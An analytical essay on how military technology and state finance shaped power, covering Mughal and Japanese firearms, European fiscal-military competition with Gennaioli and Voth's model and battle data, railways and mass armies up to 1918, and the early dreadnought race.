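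In *Gunpowder and Firearms*, Iqtidar Alam Khan finds that muskets at first helped the Mughal centre control the empire's internal resources, but later spread among peasant communities. Khan connects their spread with growing militancy in parts of the countryside and with the empire's decline. Mughal artillery was meanwhile becoming obsolete, and failed against the Persians at Qandahar in 1652–53 and at Karnal in 1739.

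A siege train needs a foundry, draught animals, a trained crew and a treasury to pay for them, so the minimum efficient size for using heavy artillery was a rich state. For muskets it could be a village, because each one needs only one man, some powder and a little training. A siege train can overwhelm any one village, but a state has to tax hundreds of villages and cannot send the train to all of them at once. If villagers with muskets force the tax collector to bring 200 soldiers instead of 20, some villages will cost more to tax than they yield.

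The role of muskets in the Mughal decline is much less clear. Indian peasants carried arms long before they had muskets, so muskets probably made an old problem worse. McNeill puts more weight on internal disorder, fresh invasions and dependence on horses and horsemen from beyond the mountains.

Muskets could also strengthen the centre, as they did for the Ottoman sultan while he could pay the Janissaries and for Shah Abbas against the tribes. Heavy guns tended to favour the centre because few others could afford to use them, while handguns favoured whoever could arm and organize the most men, which in many places was not the ruler.

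### Japan's many gunmakers

Portuguese travellers brought arquebuses to Japan in 1543. The local lord bought them at once and told his swordsmith to make copies. Japan had excellent smiths, and within about twenty years handguns played a part in the wars between rival lords. McNeill notes that ordinary farmers could learn to use them quickly, whereas a samurai trained for years with bow and sword. Massed arquebusiers decided the Battle of Nagashino in 1575. McNeill puts their number at 10,000, though 3,000 is the more usual figure.

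The gunpowder empires thesis does not explain Japan's unification very well, because no lord had a monopoly on gunpowder weapons. The contest formula explains it better. When every side has handguns, the advantage goes to the coalition that can field the most gunners, and each victory adds land and men for the next campaign. Alliances mattered at least as much as guns, because the winners had to persuade other lords to join them. Toyotomi Hideyoshi controlled most of the country by 1590. After his death, another war brought the Tokugawa family to power in 1600.

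The Tokugawa began to restrict the making and use of guns in 1607 and had an effective monopoly on gun-making by 1625. They did not confiscate every weapon, and Christian rebels still had handguns in 1637, but guns did not matter in another Japanese war for more than two centuries. The long peace left lords with little reason to maintain gunmen, and samurai were glad to be rid of a weapon that let commoners kill them. The government had also closed the country to almost all foreign trade, which made its monopoly easier to keep.

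The Tokugawa monopoly on handguns came after Japan's unification, so it cannot have caused unification, but it may have helped the Tokugawa keep power. Mughal India had no similar control over handguns, which continued to spread there.

### Sharman, Parker and European expansion

Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He rejects many historians' use of the military revolution to explain how Europeans built empires in Asia. His article *Myths of military revolution* (2018) points out that expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the revolution in Europe. European states fought one another with huge armies and massed musketeers, but the forces they sent abroad were tiny and seldom fought that way.

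Sharman attributes European expansion to local allies, disease in the Americas and, above all, deference. Europeans in Asia usually needed a strong ruler's permission to trade, and they took care not to provoke him. They wanted control of sea routes, while the great Asian empires cared mostly about land. Sharman also doubts that copying European methods helped non-Western states. In his view, those that did so often became easier to conquer, and opponents who used irregular tactics gave Europeans more trouble.

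Parker answers critics such as Sharman by pointing out that the states of western Europe could claim less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 but just over a third by 1775, when they also dominated the oceans. He attributes much of this to heavy artillery, artillery fortresses, sailing warships and massed firepower, and to Europeans' ability to combine them. Parker accepts that other armies developed some of the same techniques. An Ottoman chronicler described Janissaries firing by ranks in 1595, the year the Dutch held their first mass drill. Parker still maintains that the scale of change in Europe was unique.

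The amount of land Europeans controlled is a poor measure of their strength against the Asian empires. Much of the third of the world's land that Parker says they held by 1800 was in Siberia and the Americas, and McNeill thinks disease did more than guns to destroy and displace the peoples of the Americas.

Parker's case is stronger at sea. Off Diu in western India in 1509, Portuguese cannon destroyed a much larger Muslim fleet. The Ottomans made excellent guns, but the Muslim fleet's light galleys could not withstand the recoil of heavy ones. Using heavy guns at sea required strongly built ships and a lot of metal, which local rulers probably found too expensive. Even so, Indian traders evaded Portuguese patrols in small boats and undercut Portuguese prices, so Portugal commanded the sea without controlling the coastal trade, let alone the interior.

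The British conquest of India came later and depended heavily on money and organization. The East India Company gained control of Bengal's taxes after 1757, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. The Royal Navy protected its links with London. The Company spent much of this revenue on infantry drilled in the European manner. Most of its soldiers were Indians, known as sepoys. In *Naukar, Rajput, and sepoy*, Kolff traces them to the market for peasant soldiers that had existed in northern India since at least the fifteenth century.

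## Taxes, standing armies and victory in Europe, 1500–1800

The East India Company could pay its sepoys because it had taken over Bengal's taxes. By then, European rulers had been trying to raise money to fight one another for three centuries, and some had raised far more than others. Economists have tried to measure how much the money helped them win, and to explain why the effort to raise it strengthened some states and ruined others.

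### Cheaper guns and dearer wars

Weapons became cheaper. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) compares the prices of English and French weapons with the cost of the labour, metal, wood and capital that went into them. If the price of a gun fell relative to these costs, gunmakers must have been producing more from the same inputs. By this measure, productivity in French cannon-making grew by 0.6% a year between 1463 and 1785, when productivity in large industries seldom grew by more than 0.1% a year. At 0.6% a year, a cannon in 1785 cost about a seventh as much, relative to its inputs, as one in 1463. Productivity in English pistol-making grew by 0.8% a year between 1556 and 1706.

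The price records are patchy. Hoffman has only seven prices for English muskets, and his estimate for French muskets, 0.1% a year, could easily be zero. Part of the fall in French cannon prices came from a switch from bronze to cast iron. But his prices are not adjusted for quality, which improved considerably. In about 1600, French infantry averaged one successful shot per man every five minutes, because fewer than half the men had guns and half the shots misfired. By 1750, with flintlocks, ramrods, paper cartridges and bayonets (which let armies do without pikemen), they averaged two per man every minute.

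War still became more expensive, because a ruler's costs depended on how much he bought as well as on the price. If the price of a musket halves and two rival kings each buy three times as many, both spend 50% more and neither gains an advantage. Pay was also a larger expense than weapons, and a standing army had to be paid in peacetime too. Gennaioli and Voth's 2012 draft of *State Capacity and Military Conflict* puts the total size of European armies, excluding Russia's and the Ottomans', at 300,000 men in 1550 and more than a million in 1780. At sea, England beat the Spanish Armada in 1588 largely with converted merchant ships, but after 1650 the naval powers kept permanent fleets, with dockyards and supply yards.

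By Hoffman's figures, France spent 3% to 7% of its national income on the military in 1752, a year of peace. That was a heavy burden for a poor economy. The United States spent a share roughly in the same range at the end of the Cold War.

### Tournaments and Tilly

Hoffman explains the effort by comparing European warfare to a tournament in which the winner takes a prize and the others get nothing. The contestants were kings and princes who had learned from childhood to seek glory in war. They competed for that glory and for the revenue of conquered land, and the rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost. After each war the losers copied the winner's weapons and methods, so the next war began from a more advanced level.

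Rivals could copy military innovations quickly. In *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest* (2006), an earlier draft, Hoffman describes how the Dutch put volley fire into practice in 1599. A printed description appeared by 1603, and Dutch instructors taught the technique to allied armies. A better design therefore gave only a temporary lead, while a ruler who could outspend his rivals kept that advantage as long as his revenue lasted. Hoffman expects rulers who found it costly to raise money to stay out of the tournament.

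He thinks tournaments of this kind were rare outside Europe. In eighteenth-century India, raising taxes was too difficult politically. In Japan, the tournament ended when the Tokugawa won.

The sociologist Charles Tilly made a broader claim about European history, that "war made the state and the state made war." Rulers needed taxes to fight, so they built offices to collect them, and the rulers who did this well absorbed the others. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation*, which sets the influence of the Church against this account, gives the usual figures of as many as 500 independent states in Europe in 1500 and about 30 four centuries later. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) defends Tilly's claim as an explanation of how European states expanded their territory.

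But many societies fought constantly without building strong states. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) gives medieval Europe, precolonial Bali and China's Warring States period as examples, though China is a doubtful one, since those wars ended in the highly centralized Qin empire. As Europe's states grew, the share of years in which at least one great power was at war fell from 95% in the sixteenth century to 78% in the eighteenth. Poland fought many wars and still disappeared as a state. Gennaioli and Voth argue that war strengthens states only when money matters enough to the outcome, and that even then it strengthens only some states.

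### A model of two kings

Their model starts with a country of many districts, each with a nobleman who collects and keeps the taxes. Merchants who trade across a boundary pay twice, which reduces trade. A king who takes over the taxes can charge merchants once and let trade grow, but first he has to buy off or defeat the noblemen. He begins with the weakest, so each further district costs him more than the last. The total cost of raising revenue R is cR², where c is higher in a country with deeper internal divisions. If peace is certain, the king collects R in each of two periods. He chooses R to maximize 2R − cR², which gives R = 1/c.

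In the model, two such kings go to war with probability θ. The war uses up both kings' revenue in the first period. In the second, the winner collects the taxes of both countries and the loser gets nothing. If their armies are the same size, the contest formula gives each king's chance of winning, with tax revenue as the resource and λ in place of m. λ measures how much the outcome depends on money, and Gennaioli and Voth treat the military revolution as a rise in λ.

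The threat of war gives a king one reason to raise more revenue and two reasons to raise less. More revenue improves his chance of capturing his rival's taxes. But he may lose whatever he builds up, and the war will consume part of it in any case. If the two countries are equally divided, each king raises

R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

The threat of war therefore increases revenue only if λ is greater than 3. If the chance of war is 50%, each king raises 75% of his peacetime revenue when λ = 1 and 125% when λ = 5. (Gennaioli and Voth prove that an equilibrium exists for λ up to 1. Above that, the formula describes the symmetric equilibrium if there is one.) When λ is low, extra money hardly changes the odds of winning, so a king who builds an efficient tax system runs a high risk of losing it to his enemy.

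To study unequal countries at higher values of λ, they replace the contest formula with a straight line, p = ½ + λ(R₁ − R₂). Here p is the first king's chance of winning, R₁ and R₂ are the two kings' revenues, and λ is on a different scale than in the contest formula. The threat of war now increases a king's revenue if λ is more than three-quarters of his own c. The table applies this to an invented case in which the chance of war is 40% and c is 1 in the cohesive country and 1.2 in the divided one.

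| λ | Cohesive king's revenue, relative to peace | Divided king's revenue, relative to peace | Chance that the cohesive king wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 88% | 84% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 103% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 113% | 102% | 76% |

In the first row, both kings neglect their tax systems. In the second, the cohesive king expects to win and invests, while the divided king expects to lose and holds back. Gennaioli and Voth describe rulers who hold back in this way as rationally dropping out of the competition. If the divided country also gets less military strength from each unit of revenue, a further rise in λ can make its king cut his revenue outright. In the third row, money matters so much that even the divided king does better by building up his state, so every ruler who has survived that long does so.

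### Who attacks whom

In the model so far, war breaks out by chance. Gennaioli and Voth then let each king decide whether to fight once a quarrel has arisen, and assume that fighting destroys part of the revenue at stake.

Suppose one king has a revenue of 3 and the other 1, and war would destroy a tenth of the total, leaving 3.6 for the winner. The poorer king gains by attacking if his chance of winning is above 28%, because 28% of 3.6 is about 1, his current revenue. The richer king needs a chance above 83%. Under the contest formula, the poorer king wins 37% of the time when λ = 0.5, so he attacks. When λ = 1, he wins 25% of the time and his rival 75%, so neither attacks. When λ = 2, the richer king wins 90% of the time, so he attacks.

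Wars are therefore common when λ is either low or high, but they have opposite effects. When λ is low, poor rulers gamble on capturing a rich prize, and war tends to move revenue from large states to small ones. When λ is high, rich rulers attack poor ones, and war concentrates revenue and territory in fewer hands. We can't infer from the frequency of war alone which effect it is having, and this may be why Tilly's claim fits some periods and not others.

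### The evidence from 374 battles

To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected the results of 374 battles in Europe, 80 of them at sea, and compared the revenues of the two sides. About 257 battles had enough data for the main regressions. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in relative revenue raised the richer side's chance of success from 0.545 to 0.628. A larger population made no systematic difference.

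Before 1650 the richer side won less than half of its battles, and a bigger lead in revenue did not improve its chances. Draws count as failures for the richer side, so the poorer side did not necessarily win more than half. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and its chances rose with its lead in revenue.

The regressions support this change only weakly. The coefficient on relative revenue is 0.45 for the 38 battles before 1650, which is not statistically significant, and 0.62 for the 215 after. Gennaioli and Voth call the second result highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level. The two coefficients differ by 0.17, and their reported t-statistics imply a standard error of about 0.5 for that difference, so chance could easily explain it. When battles fought with allies are left out, the coefficient is larger in the early period (1.49, from 22 battles) than in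 the later one (0.66, from 157). The data suggest that money helped, but they cannot establish that it helped more after 1650.

Multiplying these probit coefficients by about 1.6 gives a rough equivalent of λ in the contest formula. That puts λ at about 1 after 1650, well below the 3 at which the threat of war starts to strengthen two evenly matched states. But a war usually includes several battles, and small advantages add up. If battles were independent, a side that wins 62.8% of them would win most of a series of nine about 79% of the time. Over nine such battles, a λ of 1 becomes about 2.5, which is still below 3.

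The sample leaves out sieges, which were far more common than battles and probably depended more on money. One English soldier of the 1670s estimated that there were twenty sieges for every battle. The article's text also defines the revenue gap by total revenue, while its data appendix defines it by revenue per head relative to wages, so it is unclear which the regressions compare. A small, heavily taxed country would count as the richer side under the second definition but often as the poorer side under the first.

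### Divergence in taxation

The differences in taxation are much larger. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as annual tax revenue per head divided by the daily urban wage. In England it rose from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only 5% in 1780. In the 2012 draft's estimates, Venice's receipts only doubled while England's grew 78-fold.

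Gennaioli and Voth test the model's prediction that divided states would fall behind. They measure division by a state's area, its ethnic diversity and the number of independent states that had existed on its territory in 1300. Before 1650, tax pressure never fell from one fifty-year period to the next in the more cohesive states, and it fell 12.5% of the time in the more divided ones. After 1650, it fell 12.5% of the time in the cohesive states and 33% of the time in the divided ones. Among states whose neighbours were often at war, both groups raised their taxes more slowly than average before 1650, but only the divided states did so afterwards.

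This pattern fits the model better than the simple claim that war makes states. But the fiscal regressions use only 53 observations, and they support divergence between cohesive and divided states more clearly than they support divided states dropping out. Divided states also collected more tax on average in periods when money mattered more in battle, though their increase was less than half that of cohesive states.

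Poland comes closest to the model's divided kingdom. Its assembly of nobles, the sejm, required unanimity, so a single opponent could block a reform, and attempts to build a stronger tax system failed. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795. However, Poland might have taxed itself far better under majority voting, even with the same nobles and regional differences.

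The Ottoman case has another possible explanation. The sultans usually kept the existing taxes of each province they conquered, and over time many provinces became effectively self-governing. Gennaioli and Voth note that the empire also fought nomads, against whom gunpowder weapons were much less useful. In the model's terms, the Ottomans may have had a lower λ as well as a higher c.

Gennaioli and Voth say they are only checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not trying to identify a causal effect. Wealth, trade and administration changed over the same three centuries, and any of them could have raised both taxes and the chance of victory.

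Credit is another possible explanation, but the model leaves it out. In the 1570s Spain's military spending was about one and a half times its tax revenue, and it had to borrow the difference. A state that could borrow at low interest could field a much larger army than its annual taxes would pay for. The 2012 draft cites research that found lower interest rates in countries with representative assemblies.

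Assemblies could also make taxation easier. In an extension of Gennaioli and Voth's model, a king reduces the noblemen's resistance by promising them a share of the revenue and setting up institutions that hold him to it. In their regressions, states that placed more constraints on their rulers collected more tax, even after controlling for the importance of money in war. So England's Parliament may explain part of the English increase that the model attributes to cohesion. In their survey *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman treat new methods of public finance as a key part of how Europeans gained their military advantage.

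### Revenue and size

Population did not predict victory, and no state with a very large territory collected much tax per head, so the new warfare did not clearly favour large states. Distance made taxes harder to collect, and large states usually contained more regions with privileges to defend. Spain never managed to tax its other lands as it taxed Castile. The Dutch case suggests that a compact, well-run state could reach the minimum efficient size for war, measured in revenue, more easily than one would expect from its area.

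Conquest could still bring increasing returns, because a successful state could extend its methods to new land. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, replaced its tax farmers with salaried officials and suppressed the assembly that had represented local interests. The province's annual taxes more than doubled, so Prussia and Silesia together produced more revenue than they had separately, which is the test for an economy of scale. But size alone does not explain the increase, because Austria was the larger state.

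## Railways, conscription and mass armies, 1859–1918

Gennaioli and Voth found that before 1800 a larger population did not help a state win battles. One likely reason is that no state could turn much of its population into soldiers. Great powers at war in the eighteenth century had on average 1.6% of their people under arms, while France had more than 15% in the First World War.

### Why armies could not grow into the millions

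*Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022) describes the supply wagons of the American Civil War. Six mules pulled two tons at 15 miles a day, and half of the load was fodder. With these wagons, an army could carry about ten days' supplies, even in perfect conditions.

Before railways, armies took food from the country they marched through, so local farming limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) that an army of millions would have starved "in short order" before the railway.

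A freight train of the 1860s could pull up to 150 tons and travel five times as fast as a wagon. Allowing for the mules' fodder, one train could deliver as much in a given time as about 750 wagons drawn by 4,500 mules. The telegraph made it possible to command millions of men, which no general could have done through messengers on horseback.

Railways also allowed armies to include reservists from civilian life instead of relying on hardened regulars. Understanding Society's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) quotes the historian Michael Howard, who points out that men who travelled by train arrived in good condition instead of worn out by weeks of marching. Unlike soldiers in a standing army, reservists supported themselves until the army recalled them.

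### Tracks without timetables

In the early winter of 1850, Austria sent 75,000 men by rail to the Silesian frontier. The journey of about 150 miles took 26 days, as long as it would have taken to march. Pratt (1915), in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914*, blames single tracks, bad weather, a shortage of staff and rolling stock, and a lack of preparation. The following year, a better-run operation moved 14,500 men 187 miles in two days, compared with about fifteen on foot.

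In the war of 1859 against Austria, French railways carried 604,000 men in 86 days, but the army's supplies did not keep up. On 25 June, the day after the French and their allies defeated the Austrians, the French troops could not pursue the enemy because they had nothing to eat except biscuits, most of them too mouldy to swallow.

Any major power could build or buy railways, and private companies often paid for them. To use them in war, a government also needed registers of the men liable for service, a reserve of trained men, and a general staff, which is a permanent body of officers who plan for war in peacetime. These were costly and took longer to acquire than the railways.

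Much of the staff's work went into timetables. Pratt describes how planners recorded the gradients, platforms, water supplies and rolling stock of every line, including lines that would carry no troops but could supply wagons. They then calculated how many wagons each kind of unit needed, how long it took to board, and how closely one train could follow another.

Prussia started early, introducing universal conscription in 1813, although wealthier men still found ways to avoid it. It began using trains in its annual mobilization exercises in 1859, and its general staff set up a railway section in 1864.

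### Prussia and Austria in 1866

In April 1866 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, argued that if there was to be a war with Austria, Prussia should decide on it at once. In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, he calculated that Prussia could use five railway lines to concentrate its army on the border in 25 days. Austria had only one line to Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men.

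Moltke also estimated the two sides' strength on the 31st day. Prussia would have more than 250,000 men. Austria could bring up at most 100,000 on its single line, to join about 74,000 Austrians and Saxons nearer the front. If Bavaria let Austria use its railway through Regensburg, Austria could bring up 182,000. The extra 82,000 men would be about twice as many as Bavaria itself could provide.

Austria ordered full mobilization on 27 April, while Prussia did not call up its reserves until 12 May, according to William Welsh of Warfare History Network. Prussia caught up by using its railways, which moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses in 21 days according to Weapons and Warfare, and it won the war in seven weeks.

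The victory alone cannot show how much the railways mattered, because the Prussian infantry also had a much faster-firing rifle. Prussia's railway advantage was in having five lines to Austria's one, rather than in using each line especially well. Each Prussian line carried an average of about 1,900 men a day, as well as horses, whereas Moltke's figures imply about 4,400 men a day for Austria's line.

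Its supply system worked badly, and one East Prussian battalion left in the wrong direction. Pratt describes contractors and officers sending more supplies to the front than the stations there could unload, so loaded wagons blocked the lines and other places ran short of wagons.

### Germany and France in 1870

Four years later the railways were more evenly matched. Prussia's network was the fourth densest in the world and France's the fifth, according to Weapons and Warfare, but the two countries had prepared very differently. Moltke kept revising his plans and cut the time needed for deployment from more than four weeks in 1867 to three in 1870. The French war minister, Marshal Niel, set up a commission in 1869 to draw up a similar plan. It met 29 times, but Niel died before France adopted its proposals, and the country went to war under regulations from the 1850s.

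The table combines Moltke's plan for 1866, the Prussian movement that Weapons and Warfare reports, and Pratt's figures for 1870.

| Side | Railway lines | Men | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prussia, 1866 | 5 | 197,000 | 21 |
| Austria, 1866 (Moltke's estimate) | 1 | 200,000 | 45 |
| Prussia and its German allies, 1870 | 9 | 350,000 | 11 |
| France, 1870 | lines of three companies, mainly to Metz and Strasbourg | 300,000 | 19 |

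The French railway companies sent the first troop train from Paris within 24 hours of the order and had moved 186,620 men by 26 July, only two days after the main German movement began. Counting from the start of mobilization, the Germans needed about 18 days, almost as long as the French.

In 1870 the German states assembled their units at home before putting them on trains, so they arrived complete. France tried to assemble its units and transport them at the same time, so regiments left at whatever strength they had, and reservists travelled separately to look for them. One French general telegraphed from Belfort that he had found neither his brigade nor his commander, and added, "Don't know where my Regiments are."

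The station at Metz could unload 930 wagons a day, but the supply officers refused to unload them without orders. Thousands of wagons filled the sidings and then the main lines. The commissary-general asked Paris for a million rations, although some of what he wanted may well have been in the wagons outside. The Germans eventually captured about 16,000 French wagons, many of them loaded.

Pratt also calls the supposed perfection of Germany's rail transport in 1870 a fiction. He was British and writing during a war with Germany, so he had reason to belittle German railways. But he gives specific examples, such as a train that took 90 hours to make a journey planned for 40.

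### Beyond the railhead

Railways helped an army assemble much more than they helped it advance, a limit the historian Martin van Creveld stressed in *Supplying War*. An invader could use trains only as far as the railhead, the last station they could reach, and a retreating enemy could destroy the track beyond it.

In 1870 the German armies soon left their railheads behind. They lived by foraging and buying local produce, according to the railway historian Christian Wolmar, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance*. On 5 September, 2,322 loaded wagons stood on five German lines with enough food to supply the Second Army for 26 days. The First Army had started the war with 2,000 road vehicles to carry supplies from the railway, but only 20 were available by 17 October.

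An army could still manage by foraging in 1870, when ammunition made up less than 1% of its supplies by van Creveld's estimate. The Germans who invaded France in 1914 still took most of their food from the countryside, but they could not forage for artillery shells, according to Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (2021). At the Marne that September, their leading divisions were up to 100 miles ahead of their railheads, according to Brewminate's *Supply and Logistics in World War I*, while the French were fighting in front of a railway network they had greatly improved since 1870.

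A retreating army moved closer to its own railways while an advancing one moved away from them, so railways gave a defender some of the advantage that artillery fortresses had once given. Both sides could put millions of men in the field, but neither could easily use them to conquer another large state.

### What size added

Prussia's lead in organization did not last. France created a military railway commission in 1872, and later set up a commission for each large railway company, in which its general manager and a staff officer prepared for war. Pratt judged that in 1914 the French and British railways performed as well as the German ones. Once every great power had timetables and reserves, the number of men each could call up mattered more.

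Small states could no longer make up for their size by hiring foreigners, because hiring could not produce an army of five million. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners had made up half of the Dutch Republic's forces, and more than four-fifths of those under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Railways themselves could also do little for a small country. The German writer Carl Eduard Pönitz praised Belgium's network in 1842 as an example to his countrymen, but Germany still overran most of Belgium in 1914.

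This was mostly an advantage of size and only partly an economy of scale. Ten small states with the combined population of one large state could have trained as many reservists, but each would have needed its own general staff, and they would have had to agree on a single timetable. In 1866 Austria needed Bavaria's permission to use a second railway line. An alliance could get much of the same benefit as a large state if its members cooperated, as the south German states did in 1870 when they made three lines available for a common plan.

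### Evidence from four centuries of armies

Onorato and colleagues measured the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Their data cover 443 country-years of war, each a year in which a particular great power was fighting. They tested whether wartime armies changed after three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when railways first played a large part in a war; and 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available. The estimates compare each country with itself over time, and each row shows the change from the previous period.

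| Period | Change in wartime army | Change in share of population under arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 1789 | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 percentage points (not significant) |
| After 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 percentage points |
| After 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 percentage points |

The year 1859 is less of a turning point than it appears in the table. Over the nineteenth century as a whole, great powers at war had an average of 1.7% of their people under arms, about the same as in the two centuries before. The average doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars. When Onorato and colleagues estimated the dates of Britain's turning points statistically, they got 1914 and 1954. Mass armies thus came decades after the first military railways. States may have needed that time to build up conscription and reserves, but causes other than railways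 may also explain the growth of armies.

A more direct test uses the length of each country's railway track. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or between 32,000 and 35,000 after controlling for population, income and other factors. Track length also accounts for most of the growth in armies after 1859, but only part of the rise in mobilization. When it is added to the regression, the estimated increase in army size falls from 2.03 million soldiers to 219,000 and is no longer significant. The estimated increase in the share of the population under arms falls from 2.1 percentage points to 1.2 and remains significant (p = 0.012), although the paper's introduction describes both increases as losing significance.

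States that planned to fight large wars might have built more railways for that purpose, which would produce the same correlation. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite Dan Bogart's finding that governments facing military threats tended to take over their railways and that nationalized networks then grew more slowly. Private companies still owned 74% of the track in his sample in 1900. This makes reverse causation less likely for Europe as a whole. But Weapons and Warfare notes that military aims influenced railway building in France and Germany, though they did not determine the shape of either network.

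Track length also partly reflects a country's size and wealth. When track is measured per unit of land area instead, the link with mobilization holds, but the link with army size is not statistically significant in every version. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, an extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with only 7,000 to 11,000 more soldiers. Leaving out both world wars weakens the results for track, especially for mobilization.

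The explanation for the fall in army size after 1970 has even less support. Onorato and colleagues attribute the fall to weapons that can hit distant targets precisely, which make mass armies less useful. But few wars since 1970 have involved great powers, and the link between cruise missiles and army size disappears when the world wars are left out. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* adds that some early figures are paper strengths, which governments had reason to exaggerate, and that the data exclude reserves and colonial troops.

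### Nationalism and draft evasion

Many scholars trace mass armies to nationalism. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in 1993 that competing states encouraged nationalism because they needed motivated soldiers, and he treated the French Revolution as the turning point. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared the *levée en masse*, which let it oblige anyone to serve in France's defence.

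The French army reached 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747, though the share of the population under arms was only 60% higher. By 1797 that share had fallen by half, to an ordinary level for the eighteenth century. Napoleon had 800,000 men on paper in 1812. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times larger than that, and the share of the population under arms was six times higher.

Patriotism did not bring in everyone Napoleon called up. In *Drafting the Great Army*, Rouanet and Piano identify draft evasion as the major obstacle to his conscription system.

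Onorato and colleagues use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, since governments taught national loyalty in schools. Literacy on its own was not associated with larger armies, but it generally was in countries with a lot of railway track. They conclude that nationalism made men willing to fight but had little effect on the size of armies until railways could supply them. This reasonably reconciles the two explanations, although literacy could also matter because educated men make more useful soldiers.

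More railway track was associated with universal conscription, but not with conscription in general. Several states conscripted some of their poorer subjects as early as the seventeenth century but, except in Prussia, conscription without exemptions for the rich came after military railways. According to the working paper, Austria introduced it in 1868, Russia in 1874, France permanently in 1905 and Britain in 1916.

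Railways could also make it harder to find recruits. In *Resisting the Blood Tax*, Pruett (2024) found more draft evasion in the parts of French West Africa where railways expanded. Railways drew people to the towns and gave them other ways to earn a living, and officials and local chiefs found it harder to keep track of men who moved.

Cogneau and Mo (2024) nevertheless find that the French consistently met their recruitment targets in the region between 1919 and 1949. The two findings are compatible, because a government can fill a quota despite evasion by taking a larger share of the men who appear. The colonial army wanted only a small part of the population, and evasion on the same scale would have been a more serious problem for a state trying to mobilize one person in seven.

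### The price of millions of soldiers

The philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick argued in 1883 that a very large army had to rely on conscription, because paying every soldier a market wage would require ruinous taxes. Conscription is itself a tax, levied in service instead of money. A government that conscripts millions of people, including the middle classes, has a reason to offer them something in return, because so many people are hard to coerce and reluctant soldiers may desert. Onorato and colleagues trace the idea that those who fight gain political rights to an Athenian text from the fifth century BC.

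Governments made such concessions in the age of mass armies. A few countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. Earlier research by Scheve and Stasavage links mass warfare to more progressive taxes, which take a larger share from the rich. The social policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued that mass warfare also helped create the welfare state. Other researchers have found that governments invested in schooling when they faced military rivals.

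Cause and effect are hard to separate in this evidence. In the great-power data, the share of the population under arms was about 1.3 percentage points higher in democracies at war than in other states, but the democracies' armies were not significantly larger. Governments may have extended the vote because they needed soldiers, or citizens who already had the vote may have been more willing to serve.

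Autocracies could also raise enormous armies. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014), Russia drafted more than 7 million men in the first year of World War I. The tsar had conceded little to them, and revolution overthrew him in 1917. This can be read as evidence that rulers did not need to trade concessions for military service, because he got the soldiers anyway, or as evidence that conceding so little contributed to his overthrow.

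The colonies are the clearest exception. French West African recruits could not vote, and conscription was one of several kinds of forced labour. More than 25,000 West African soldiers died on the French front, according to *Enforcing Colonial Rule*. In the British colonies, once the war had reduced customs revenue, Kenya's government raised its head tax and Nigeria's introduced new ones, according to Ward's *WWI and Direct Taxation in Colonial Africa*. A head tax normally charges rich and poor the same amount, so these taxes were regressive. Colonial subjects still had some influence. Cogneau and Mo find that sharp increases in the head tax led to protests, and that officials then moderated the rates in times of crisis.

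The need for soldiers probably gave ordinary people more bargaining power, but they gained most where they could already use it through parliaments, parties or unions. Railways and conscription could therefore centralize military power in a national government while making that government more dependent on its citizens. Most great-power democracies have since ended conscription or sharply reduced their armies, and have kept universal suffrage and public welfare.

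## The dreadnought race, 1905–1914

Naval power depended much more on money than on manpower. In 1907 HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that gave its name to a new type, had a crew of 700, fewer than an infantry battalion. It cost £1.67 million to £1.79 million, depending on the account.

### What Dreadnought combined

Earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and a larger number of lighter ones. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where the shells splashed, and as ranges grew they had trouble telling heavy splashes from light ones. Dreadnought had a uniform battery of ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to either side, so it had about twice the firepower at long range and its gunners could see where their shells fell. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines. These saved about 1,100 tons compared with piston engines and gave it a speed of 21 knots,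 about three more than most battleships of the time.

Dreadnought's extra firepower added little to its cost. The ship cost less than a tenth more than Lord Nelson, a battleship of the older type that Britain was building at the same time for about £1.65 million.

The idea behind Dreadnought was public. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for an all-big-gun ship in 1903, and the United States Navy began designing one in 1904. Japan started building Satsuma five months before Britain started Dreadnought, but Japan was short of heavy guns, and Satsuma received only four of the twelve 12-inch guns its designers had planned.

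Portsmouth dockyard finished Dreadnought in 14 months, which was partly a show of strength. The yard had stockpiled material since May 1905, and up to 3,000 men worked 69 hours a week on the ship. The next three British dreadnoughts each took two to two and a half years. Nassau, the first German one, took 26 months and entered service in October 1909.

### Why Germany could copy it

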